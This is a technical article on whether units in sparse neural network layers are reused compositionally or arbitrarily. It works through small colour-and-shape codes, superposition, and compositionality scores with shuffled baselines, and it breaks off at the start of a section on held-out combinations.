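# Compositional and arbitrary reuse of units in sparse neural network layers

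## Why one unit can respond to many inputs

A unit in a neural network layer can respond to many inputs through compositional or arbitrary reuse. Suppose a unit is active on both "red car" and "red hat". If the reuse is compositional, the unit stands for red, which the two phrases share, and someone can learn what it means by studying that unit alone. If the reuse is arbitrary, the unit is one symbol in the separate codes for "red car", "red hat" and "clarinet", much as the digit 7 appears in the phone numbers of unrelated people. The unit then has no meaning of its own, so any explanation has to include several units at once.

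### Layers, units and the top-k rule

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer is made of units that can be active or silent on a given input, and a unit's activation is the number that measures how active it is. Usually a unit is a neuron, which multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the unit is an expert, a small network that a router switches on only for some inputs.

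A layer is sparse if only a few of its units are active on any one input. The most direct way to make a layer sparse is the top-k rule, also known as k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. For example, if five units have activations 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.7 and 0.9, and k = 2, the layer outputs 0, 2.1, 0, 1.7 and 0. The fifth unit is set to zero only because two others are larger. If the second unit's activation were 0.5 instead, the fifth unit would keep its value of 0.9.

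Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the rule to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In their design the choice of the k units is the only nonlinear step, and everything after it is a plain weighted sum. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the rule inside the layers of a small language model, where each layer computes

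MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x)).

Here x is the layer's input vector, the rows of V_in determine how strongly each unit activates, and each column of V_out is one unit's fixed output vector. The active set S(x) contains the units that the selection keeps for input x. The layer's output is the sum of these units' output vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation.

A unit's firing set is the set of all inputs on which it is active. Firing sets and active sets contain the same information, which can be shown in a grid with a row for every input, a column for every unit, and a tick wherever the unit is active on the input. Each row gives an input's active set, and each column gives a unit's firing set. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) let each unit stand for a set of items, so that the network encodes a particular item as the intersection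 of the sets of its active units.

Reuse follows from simple arithmetic. Each input activates k units, so the average unit is active on k times the number of inputs, divided by the number of units. The main model of Korznikov and colleagues has 8,192 units in each layer and k = 8, so the average unit is active on one token in 1,024 (a token is a word or piece of a word), or nearly a thousand tokens in a million. This count doesn't show whether those tokens have anything in common.

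### Features

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "past tense". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three more precise definitions. Defining a feature as any function of the input would count a mixture like "cat plus car" just as much as "cat". Defining it as any property that people understand would exclude regularities that nobody has a word for yet. They lean towards defining it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, though they acknowledge that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, listing a small network's features also requires guessing which properties would get their own neurons in a larger one.

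A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one describable property and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of a polysemantic unit, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Whiskers and shiny bonnets each activate the neuron, which does not track some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

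### Two kinds of reuse

In compositional reuse, a unit fires on exactly the inputs that have one particular property. Each input activates the units for all its components, so a red car activates the unit for red and the unit for car. In arbitrary reuse, a unit fires for several items or features that share no component, and the only way to describe what it responds to is to list them.

Compositional and arbitrary reuse can look the same. For example, a layer of six units with k = 2 might represent nine items, made by combining three colours with three objects.

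| Unit | Firing set in a compositional code | Firing set in an arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| A | red car, red hat, red cup | red car, blue hat, green cup |
| B | blue car, blue hat, blue cup | red hat, blue cup, green car |
| C | green car, green hat, green cup | red cup, blue car, green hat |
| D | red car, blue car, green car | red car, blue cup, green hat |
| E | red hat, blue hat, green hat | red hat, blue car, green cup |
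| F | red cup, blue cup, green cup | red cup, blue hat, green car |

In both codes, every item activates exactly two units, every unit is active on exactly three items, and no two items have the same pair of units, so statistics on how often units fire cannot distinguish the codes. The codes differ in which items share a unit. In the compositional code, "red car" shares a unit with "red hat". In the arbitrary code, "red car" has units A and D while "red hat" has B and E, and "red car" shares units only with the four items that differ from it in both colour and object. This arbitrary code is an extreme case, since under a random assignment a few items of the same colour would share a unit by chance.

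Arbitrary reuse comes in two forms, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them.

A whole-item code gives each item its own combination of units, regardless of what the item is made of. The right-hand column of the table shows one. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a whole-item code for coloured shapes, using examples Thorpe devised in 1989, and points out that it can represent far more unrelated objects than there are neurons.

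A layer with a whole-item code can still be useful, as Hinton and colleagues explain using a network that maps a word's spelling to its meaning. Each unit in the middle layer is active for a set of words and sends positive input to every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. The word "cat" activates several of these units, none of which is specific to cats. Many wrong elements receive input from one or two of the active units, but barring coincidences, only the elements that belong to "cat" receive input from all of them, so a threshold just below the number of active units removes the rest.

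In that example, the words for one unit might be all the four-letter words that begin with certain letters. The unit's reuse would then follow a describable spelling pattern and be arbitrary only with respect to meaning. Whether a unit's reuse counts as compositional or arbitrary therefore depends on which properties a researcher considers, and a researcher who considers the wrong ones can reach the wrong conclusion.

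The other form is a spread-feature code. Here the network does represent the individual components, but it uses several units for each one, and each of those units also helps represent other components. Suppose "red" activates units 1 and 2, "car" activates units 1 and 3, and "written in French" activates units 2 and 4. Unit 1 is then active for both red things and cars, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. But the activations of units 1 and 2 add up to 2 for something red and only 1 for a car or a French sentence. A fixed weighting of units, such as this sum, is a direction in activation space, where each unit's activation is one coordinate. In a spread-feature code, meanings correspond to directions rather than to single units. In Olah's coloured shapes, for instance, green corresponds to neurons A and B together, and square to D and E.

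Four units contain six different pairs, so this scheme has room for six features in four dimensions. Representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap is called superposition. The overlap can cause errors. A French sentence about a car activates all four units, so units 1 and 2 again sum to 2 although nothing red is present. Researchers call this interference, and it does little harm if such combinations are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore adopts a definition with two conditions: the directions must overlap, and a single procedure must still recover the value of each feature to within a stated error.

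Writers disagree on whether whole-item codes are also superposition. Olah counts them as its maximal case, with each pairing of colour and shape as a separate feature. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that a network that memorises like a lookup table has no meaningful features, unless every combination of bits counts as a feature. The disagreement is mostly about the word "feature". On either usage, someone who knows the directions for "green" and "square" in a spread-feature code can roughly predict how the layer will respond to a green square before seeing one, whereas a whole-item code does not allow this kind of prediction.

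### Cases in between

A unit's firing set can be a union of different cases and still make sense. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues describe neurons for dog heads that face left, others for dog heads that face right, and later neurons that respond to either, a pattern they call "unioning over cases". The later neuron is an "or" of two features, but "dog head" covers both, so it is an example of compositional reuse. The neuron for cats and cars is also an "or", but no similar concept covers both of its features. Other units respond to two or three loosely connected features, and classifying them is a matter of judgement. Any set is the union of its members, so a long enough list can "describe" any firing set. A description is useful only if it is much shorter than that list and also holds for inputs that weren't used to write it.

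Whether a unit seems polysemantic also depends on what the researcher knows, so failure to find a property common to its inputs is weak evidence that there is none. A reader commenting on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher with little physics who examines a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value goes up when the system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The researcher doesn't recognize that both changes increase entropy and concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

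A milder complication is that several units may represent the same feature if a layer has more units than features to represent. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) note in *RouterInterp* that if there are fewer narrow topics than experts, several experts may handle one topic, or some may never be used. Duplicate units are still compositional, since a single property accounts for each one's firing set. But if two units divide the red inputs between them, we can no longer infer that red is absent when one of them doesn't fire.

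The remaining case is a rotated code. If two features each have their own neuron and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic, but the feature directions are still at right angles. As Shi and colleagues stress, no information is lost, the features don't overlap, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron. Olah sets this aside as a trivial sense in which a code can be distributed. It is somewhat less trivial in a top-k layer, which selects units by comparing their individual activations. Rotating the activations before the selection can change which units are selected.

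### What the top-k rule leaves open

Korznikov and colleagues write that when the layer is wide and k is small, each neuron "must specialise". This is true in the sense that a neuron active on only one input in a thousand is selective by definition, but it does not follow that the neuron is active on only one kind of input. Both codes in the table satisfy the rule with k = 2. The rule limits how many neurons are active on each input (the ticks in a row), but not what the inputs that activate a given neuron (the ticks in a column) have in common. Korznikov and colleagues also make this distinction, since they fix the number of active neurons by construction but treat monosemanticity as something to verify by measurement.

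Training therefore determines which code a layer ends up with, and there are reasons to expect a pull toward one unit per feature as well as a pull toward overlapping codes. ReLU acts on each unit's activation separately, and the top-k rule ranks the units' activations against each other. Either operation makes the individual units special among all the possible directions. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and argue that it encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. However, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) points out that there are many more ways to encode a given computation with overlapping codes than with one unit per feature. Training therefore probably has many more overlapping solutions to settle into, even when the layer has units to spare. This argument concerns how many solutions exist, not how easily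 training reaches each kind, but it does mean that a shortage of units is not the only possible cause of polysemantic units.

The outcome matters for unit-level interpretability, which tries to explain a layer by giving each unit its own description, valid whatever other units are active. If 8 of a layer's 8,192 units are active at a time, there are about 5 × 10²⁶ possible active sets, too many to study one by one, but describing 8,192 units is feasible. If each description holds independently, the meaning of an active set is the combined meaning of its members. The weights between layers can then be interpreted too. For example, a strong connection from a wheel unit to a car unit would show that the network uses wheels to recognise cars.

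Arbitrary reuse first makes the connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. With a spread-feature code, researchers can in principle solve this by finding the feature directions and describing those instead of the units. A whole-item code has no better set of parts to find, so the explanation is reduced to a table of which item has which code.

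## Theory: what each kind of reuse makes possible

Both kinds of reuse let a layer represent more inputs than it has units, but they differ in what later layers can compute from the representation and in how much work it takes to explain that representation. Thorpe's coloured shapes are a small example of the difference.

### Thorpe's four codes

Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. Thorpe's local code gives each of the sixteen coloured shapes its own neuron. The semi-local code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs eight neurons, with two on at a time. The highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four neurons have sixteen possible on-off patterns, one for each coloured shape. In the semi-distributed code, each colour and each shape has a small group of neurons, and the groups overlap.

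Olah argues that the codes mix two separate strategies, superposition and composition, although their names suggest a single scale from local to distributed. Composition describes an object by its parts and gives each part its own neuron. The semi-local code uses only composition, and the highly distributed code uses only superposition. The semi-distributed code uses both, and the local code uses neither.

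The two strategies draw on the same limited set of activity patterns. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2^n patterns to give each combination its own, so it can represent at most m such features. If only one item occurs at a time, the layer can represent 2^m items. Eight neurons could represent 8 features that combine freely or 256 items that never occur together, and either choice uses all 256 patterns. A layer can mix the two strategies because most inputs contain only a few features at once, so many combinations never occur and their patterns can be used for something else.

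### Sixteen objects and eight units

Thorpe's codes differ in how many neurons they use, how many are on, and what the neurons stand for. To isolate the last difference, we can compare two codes that both use eight units with k = 2.

In the compositional code, units 1 to 4 stand for red, blue, green and yellow, and units 5 to 8 stand for circle, square, triangle and star. A red circle activates units 1 and 5. The sixteen objects use sixteen of the 28 possible pairs of units. The other twelve pairs, which would mean an object with two colours or two shapes, are the spare patterns in Olah's argument. The layer could use one of these pairs, such as units 1 and 2, for "clarinet", but unit 1 would then no longer mean red.

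The arbitrary code assigns the same sixteen pairs to the objects at random, one to each object. The table shows one such assignment, in which each object activates the unit for its row and the unit for its column.

| | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | green triangle | red circle | yellow square | red star |
| **Unit 2** | blue square | yellow star | red triangle | green circle |
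| **Unit 3** | blue triangle | yellow circle | green star | red square |
| **Unit 4** | blue circle | green square | yellow triangle | blue star |

Each unit's firing set is now a random choice of four objects out of sixteen. The four objects share a colour or a shape in only 8 of the 1,820 possible choices, and the chance that this happens for all eight units is about one in 18 billion. At least three of the four objects share a property in 392 of the choices, or 22%. Three of unit 5's four objects are blue, so a researcher might label it "blue", although it is inactive for the blue star and active for a green triangle.

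### What activations alone cannot show

If the sixteen objects are equally common, the two codes again have identical activation statistics, including how often each pair of units is active together. This is because changing from one code to the other only reorders the rows in a table of activations with one row for each input. Any statistic that ignores which input produced which row therefore has the same value for both codes.

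This limits what researchers can learn from a layer's eigenspectrum, which *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) uses to measure how redundant the layer's code is. The eigenspectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of units varies together. Each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. In a redundant code, most of the variation lies along a few directions, so the eigenvalues fall off steeply. A code that uses all the available patterns has a flatter spectrum. In both sixteen-object codes, six eigenvalues are 1/4 and two are 0. The zeros arise because exactly one unit in each group of four is always active, so the state of any unit can be worked out from the other three. Both codes are therefore redundant, but their eigenvalues don't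 show whether unit 1 means red.

The method does serve its original purpose. In an image autoencoder, Marshall and Kirchner found more redundancy in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Training with dropout, which randomly switches units off, generally made the eigenvalues fall faster. This fits their view that noise pushes a network towards codes that still work when some units are lost.

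They also fed the network images of a dot moving along a smooth path, and checked whether random weighted sums of the activations changed smoothly too. Unlike the eigenspectrum, this test depends on which input produced which activations, so assigning codes to inputs at random could affect the result. In the compositional code, a red circle and a red square always share a unit. In the arbitrary code, they share one with probability 6/15, as any two objects do. Compositionality scores use this difference by comparing how similar inputs are with how similar their codes are.

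The invariance argument holds only if the objects are equally common. Suppose red things are twice as common as others, and colour is independent of shape. In the compositional code, unit 1 is then active more often, but the colour units remain uncorrelated with the shape units. A random assignment usually spreads the extra red objects over several units and creates correlations between the groups. The activations would then help distinguish the two codes, but only for someone who knows how colours and shapes are distributed in the inputs.

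### What a later neuron can select

Suppose a neuron in the next layer has to fire for red objects and no others. It adds up the activations of the eight units, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The compositional code makes this easy, because the neuron can put all its weight on unit 1.

It is impossible with the arbitrary code in the table. The red circle activates units 1 and 6, and the red triangle activates units 2 and 7, so their totals add up to the sum of the weights of units 1, 2, 6 and 7. The totals for the yellow square (units 1 and 7) and the yellow star (units 2 and 6) add up to the same sum. If both red objects pass the threshold, at least one of the yellow ones must too.

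The same problem arises whenever two chosen objects are at opposite corners of a rectangle in the table and the objects at the other two corners are not chosen. To avoid it, the rows must be nested, meaning that for any two rows, the columns chosen in one include all the columns chosen in the other. Nesting is also sufficient. It lets us reorder the columns so that each row's chosen objects come first. We then give each row's unit a weight equal to the number of objects chosen in that row, and each column's unit a weight of minus its position. The total is zero or more for the chosen objects and negative for all the others.

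A random deal puts the four red objects in four random cells, and we can count the nested arrangements by the number of red objects in each row.

| Chosen cells in each occupied row | Count | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 rows | 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 × 3 rows, 4 sets of three columns, 3 places for the single cell | 144 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 pairs of rows, 6 pairs of columns | 36 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 4 × 3 ways to assign rows, 6 pairs of columns, 2 choices of shared column | 144 |
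| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 4 columns | 4 |

A single threshold neuron can pick out a given colour in 332 of the 1,820 deals, or 18%. On average, this works for about one and a half of the eight colours and shapes in a deal. In the deal shown, it works only for blue. A neuron can select blue by giving units 4 and 5 a weight of 2 and units 2, 3 and 8 a weight of 1, and firing when the total is at least 3.

The rectangle problem also limits the compositional code. No threshold neuron can fire for the red circle and the blue square but not for the red square or the blue circle. (If two objects appear together, this code also fails to show which colour belongs to which shape.) Olah points out that a local code has no such restriction, since a later neuron can give each object its own weight. With sixteen local units, that neuron could select any of the 65,536 possible groups of objects, compared with only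 6,902 under either eight-unit code. The arbitrary code allows as many groups as the compositional code, but few of its groups are ones that a task about colours or shapes would need.

Passing a threshold is a weak requirement, because the total can vary a lot among the objects that pass. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from a stricter requirement, in which a weighted sum must be within a fixed error of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent. They prove that when two features meet only the weaker requirement, even another layer of neurons may be unable to separate inputs that have both features from the rest. The stricter definition is also the basis for constructions that compute many functions with shared neurons.

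If we require an error below 1/4 in the sixteen-object example, the number of arrangements that work drops from 332 to 8. In any rectangle, the totals at one pair of opposite corners must have the same sum as the totals at the other pair. If the red objects don't fill a whole row or column, the desired values in some rectangle have sums that differ by at least 1, and four errors below 1/4 cannot make up the difference. In this example, then, a later neuron can read "red" accurately as a number only if some unit already represents red.

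A linear probe (a weighted sum that a researcher fits to detect a property) can detect more properties in a layer that has more units relative to its number of items. In the local code, a probe can find "red" by adding up the four neurons for red objects, though Olah doubts that such a code has a "red" feature. If a probe works on the items used to fit it, that may only show that the layer has enough units to distinguish those items.

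### Why arbitrary reuse defeats unit-level interpretability

In either code, learning that unit 1 is active narrows sixteen objects down to four. In the compositional code, those four are the red objects, so unit 1 means "red" whichever other unit is active. In the arbitrary code, the meaning of unit 1 depends on the other active unit. With unit 5 it means "green triangle", and with unit 6 it means "red circle".

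The weights become hard to explain for the same reason. The neuron that selects blue has a weight of 2 from unit 4, but two of unit 4's four objects aren't blue. The weight helps the blue circle and blue star pass the threshold, and the green square and yellow triangle fail only because the neuron's weights from units 6 and 7 are 0. We therefore can't explain the weight of 2 by looking at unit 4 alone.

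The arbitrary code also takes longer to explain. Eight short descriptions cover the compositional code, whereas the arbitrary code needs a table of sixteen entries. It takes about 10 bits to specify which unit stands for which colour or shape, and about 44 bits to specify a random deal. The gap widens quickly as the number of attributes and values grows. If inputs have eight attributes with 1,024 possible values each, a compositional code needs 8,192 descriptions to cover about 10²⁴ possible inputs, while an arbitrary code needs an entry for every input.

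The network faces this problem too, since its earlier weights have to produce the right active set for each item. It cannot learn a table of 10²⁴ unrelated entries, so an arbitrary code for whole items can only cover a limited number of them. Even a code that a network can produce may be hard to decipher. Marshall and Kirchner describe a task whose optimal code no efficient procedure could decode, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their task is artificial, though, and doesn't show that networks learn such codes in practice.

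If a researcher ablates unit 1 (forces it to zero), four objects lose one of their two active units in either code. With the compositional code, all four are red and their shape units still work, so the network should make mistakes only about the colour of red objects. With an arbitrary code, the four objects have on average 2.9 colours and 2.9 shapes, so the errors would be scattered and the researcher could describe them only by listing them.

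An explanation should also predict cases that the researcher hasn't examined. With the compositional code, the researcher can identify all eight units from the four red objects and the three remaining circles, and then work out the active sets of the other nine objects. With the arbitrary code, the same seven objects leave nine pairs of units, which could be assigned to the other nine objects in 362,880 ways. Learning more of the table helps only by eliminating pairs already taken.

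### Reading directions instead of units

These problems come from coding whole items arbitrarily. With a spread-feature code, explanations can use directions instead. If units 1 to 4 represent six colours, each by a different pair of units, and units 5 to 8 represent six shapes in the same way, the layer can code 36 objects with k = 4. Each unit looks polysemantic because it is active for half of the colours or half of the shapes, but twelve directions, one for each colour and each shape, describe all 36 objects, including any the researcher hasn't seen.

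This works neatly because each object has exactly one colour and one shape. When more features can be active at once, their overlaps add up, so the layer must be wider to keep the features readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates the width required. Let n be the number of features, s the largest number active on any input and d the number of neurons. A linear decoder estimates each feature with a fixed weighted sum of the neurons. For it to be accurate on every combination of s features, d must grow at least as fast as (s²/log s) · log(n/s), and s² · log n is enough. A sparse decoder, which searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that could have produced the activations, needs only about s · log(n/s) neurons. The linear result assumes a fixed permitted error, and all of these formulas leave out constant factors.

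The s² comes from the worst case. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d. If all s active features push an estimate the same way, the error is about s/√d, so d must grow with s² to keep it small. Usually some features push up and others push down, so the typical error is closer to √(s/d). In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) uses this to prove that, if the feature directions are random, a width of about s · log n is enough for a linear decoder to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. For example, with 100,000 features, eight of them active, and a permitted error of 0.5, Vompa's formula without noise gives about 1,100 dimensions for a 1% chance of failure. Garg and colleagues' construction, which covers every combination, gives about 11,800.

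In all of these results, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features and depends much more on the number active at once, s. This quantifies Olah's trade-off between having more features and letting more of them combine. A whole-item code is the extreme case because it gives every item its own feature, so s = 1 and the code needs little width.

A linear decoder can also fail when the layer does contain the information, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the layer lacks the feature. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in a single neuron, one with a value of +1 and the other with −1. A ReLU applied to the activation recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, this method recovers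 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear decoder barely reduces the width required, but their result is for decoders that must be accurate on every combination of features, including the rare ones.

### Which vocabulary counts?

The choice of colours and shapes as the components can be challenged. We could call the four objects in the first row of the table "toves" and the four in the second column "raths", and invent similar words for the other rows and columns. The red circle would then be a tove rath, and the arbitrary code would have exactly one unit for each word. In this vocabulary, that code is compositional, and the code with a unit for each colour and shape looks arbitrary. Counting shared properties doesn't settle which code is compositional.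 If any set of objects counts as a property, every two of the sixteen objects share 16,384 properties, so by this count a red circle is no more similar to a red square than to a yellow star.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about scientific prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry defines something as "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. In a language where "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" are basic, "green" means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise.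 Goodman concluded that no formal test separates good words from bad ones, and that we prefer "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions. Past use is little help with a neural network, which may have learned properties that people never named.

The pattern of overlaps between active sets does not settle the question either. In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed finding the qualities that experiences share by grouping experiences that are all similar to one another. If we count two objects as similar when they share a unit, this method finds eight groups in the sixteen-object example. These groups are the firing sets of the eight units, so for the arbitrary code the method returns the toves and raths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two cases in which Goodman showed that the method fails. In the first, three items coloured green and black,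 black and red, and green and red are all similar to one another but have no colour in common. In the second, green appears only with black, and the method doesn't find green.

Under some conditions, a layer's activations determine a single vocabulary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sums of feature directions with at most K features active at a time, that these features can be recovered from the sum, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough. They prove that no other vocabulary can describe all the inputs exactly with fewer than K words each. A smaller vocabulary would need at least 2K words for some inputs. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, this person also needs a word for "no sidewalk".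 Their vocabulary is then no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and their description of the tree is longer.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory with sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features found by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. This suggests that much of the vocabulary is stable across autoencoder sizes. But the vocabulary describes the activations, and it may not match any property that people can describe. The sixteen objects don't meet the theorem's conditions, since nothing is both red and blue. Even if a similar theorem applied to them, it would identify the eight units in both codes without determining whether unit 1 means "red"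 or "tove".

We can narrow this down by looking at what later layers do. If the network has to name colours, some later neurons must respond to red things as a group. With the compositional code, they can detect red things directly from unit 1. With the arbitrary code, they usually have to combine several units through an extra layer. The task also doesn't require the network to treat toves alike. If later layers did treat all toves alike, "tove" would be a feature of the network, even if it seemed odd to us.

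New combinations provide a second test. If the network has seen hexagons but never a red one, the colour vocabulary implies that a red hexagon should activate unit 1. "Tove", as a list of four objects, implies nothing about red hexagons. Someone could extend the word to include or exclude them, but a researcher could then check either extension against unit 1's response. This only partly solves Goodman's problem, because each additional combination rules out some contrived words, but others will still fit all the results after any number of tests. Tests that use only familiar combinations may rule out none. For example, if every yellow object in the data is a star, they cannot show whether a unit stands for yellow or for yellow stars.

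## Statistical tests when the attributes of the inputs are known

If researchers know each input's attributes, such as colour and shape, they can check whether inputs that share an attribute also share units. Most measures of this come from research on emergent languages, in which neural networks develop a code to solve a task together. A sender network takes an object as input and produces a short message, and a receiver network must identify the object from the message. Each position in the message holds one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, so we can treat a position as a group of units of which exactly one is active. The sixteen-object codes are then two-symbol messages, with units 1 to 4 as the possible first symbols and units 5 to 8 as the possible second symbols.

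### Four ways to score a code

Topographic similarity measures whether similar inputs have similar codes. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, calculate it over all pairs of inputs x and y as

topsim = ρ(d_input(x, y), d_code(x, y)),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The input distance depends on how many attributes differ. For active sets, we can use the number of units that differ as the code distance. The sixteen objects form 120 pairs, of which 48 share a colour or shape and 48 share a unit. In the compositional code these are the same 48 pairs, so the score is 1. Under a random assignment, an average of 19.2 pairs share both an attribute and a unit, which corresponds to a score of exactly 0. In the arbitrary code shown earlier only 12 pairs do, and the score is −0.25.

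Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in the message is about a single attribute. It uses the entropy H(s), which is the uncertainty about a symbol in bits, and the mutual information I(s; a), which is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know attribute a. The formula is

posdis = (1/L) · Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ),

where L is the length of the message, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes that share the most and second most information with that symbol. In the compositional code, the first symbol has 2 bits of entropy and shares all of them with colour and none with shape. The second symbol does the reverse, so the code scores 1. In the arbitrary code, the first symbol shares 0.25 bits with colour and none with shape, and the second shares 0.67 bits with colour and 0.50 with shape. The two positions score 0.125 and 0.086,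 which average to 0.11.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times each vocabulary symbol occurs anywhere in the message:

bosdis = (1/V) · Σⱼ [I(nⱼ; a₁) − I(nⱼ; a₂)] / H(nⱼ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and nⱼ is the count of symbol j. This version suits a neural network layer, whose units have no natural grouping into positions. Each count is then simply whether a unit is on or off.

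Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, takes a different approach and tries to rebuild the code from parts. Each attribute value gets a vector, and a composition function ∗ combines the vectors into a predicted code, such as

f̂(red circle) = v_red ∗ v_circle.

An optimiser chooses the vectors that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real codes f(x). The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

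TRE = (1/n) · Σₓ δ(f(x), f̂(x)).

The researcher chooses the distance δ and the composition function ∗. With squared distance and addition, the compositional sixteen-object code has an error of 0. For the arbitrary code, the best vectors account for only 25% of the variation in the units' activity.

| Score | Compositional code | Arbitrary code shown earlier | Average over random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
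| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.11 | roughly 0.1 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Variation explained by adding parts | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The scores can disagree about codes that are compositional in different ways. Chaabouni and colleagues built a small code in which the first two symbols together specify one attribute and the third specifies the other. Its positional disentanglement is 1, but its topographic similarity is 0.82 and its bag-of-symbols score is 0.42. Another of their codes, in which almost every symbol has one meaning wherever it appears, has a bag-of-symbols score of 1 and a positional score of 0.43. The first code also shows that positional disentanglement can be 1 when a code uses three positions for two attributes, contrary to a description quoted in the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) that says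 the measure assumes one position per attribute.

The composition function in tree reconstruction error must be restricted. Andreas proves that if every input has its own description and the function can be anything, the error can always be zero, because the function can look up the right code. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, observed this problem when they used a small neural network with 50 hidden units as the composition function and even randomly generated codes had a low error. A code that gives every input the same message also has zero error, so the score is meaningful only for codes that distinguish the inputs.

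### Why the scores need a shuffled baseline

An arbitrary code usually looks somewhat related to the attributes by chance. In a random sixteen-object code, each symbol shares an average of 0.56 bits of information with colour and 0.56 with shape. Both disentanglement scores subtract the smaller amount of information from the larger, so they are never negative, and chance differences always raise them. Adding colour and shape vectors explains 40% of the variation in a random code because sixteen values can vary around their mean in fifteen independent ways, and these vectors cover six of them.

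To correct for this, a researcher can shuffle the labels by keeping the list of active sets, reassigning them to the objects at random, and recalculating the score, thousands of times. Shuffling leaves every activation statistic unchanged, so the results are the scores that arbitrary codes with the same activity would get. For topographic similarity in the sixteen-object example, the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The compositional code is therefore ten standard deviations above their average. The arbitrary code from the table is 2.5 standard deviations below the average, which is unusual for a random assignment, because the objects in its rows almost never share a colour or shape.

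Experiments often record many responses to the same item. Shuffling the label of each response separately destroys any connection between items and activity, so every informative code, including an arbitrary one, would score above the resulting baseline. A test for arbitrary reuse has to keep all the responses to an item together and shuffle which item they belong to.

A single score that combines several labelled attributes can also mislead. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) tested 24,576 neurons in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers generated 500 images of simple objects in five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most, counted how often each of the sixteen attribute values appeared, and calculated the entropy of the counts. They treated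 neurons with low entropy as selective, but many of these responded to several values, including one that was active for circles, squares and pink.

But this entropy ranks neurons in an unhelpful order. Suppose each image contains one object. A neuron that fires for everything red would have an entropy of about 3.1 bits, because red things come in all shapes and positions. A neuron that fires only for red circles in the top left corner would have 1.6 bits, and an unselective neuron about 4. The method would pick out neurons for whole items before neurons for single components. Calculating a separate entropy for colour, shape and position would avoid the problem. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also report that two attribute values are harder to tell apart in CLIP's output when they share more neurons, though they call the correlation weak.

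### Predicting combinations that were left out

In the held-out combination test, we check whether what we learn from some combinations carries over to others. For the sixteen objects, the test could work as follows.

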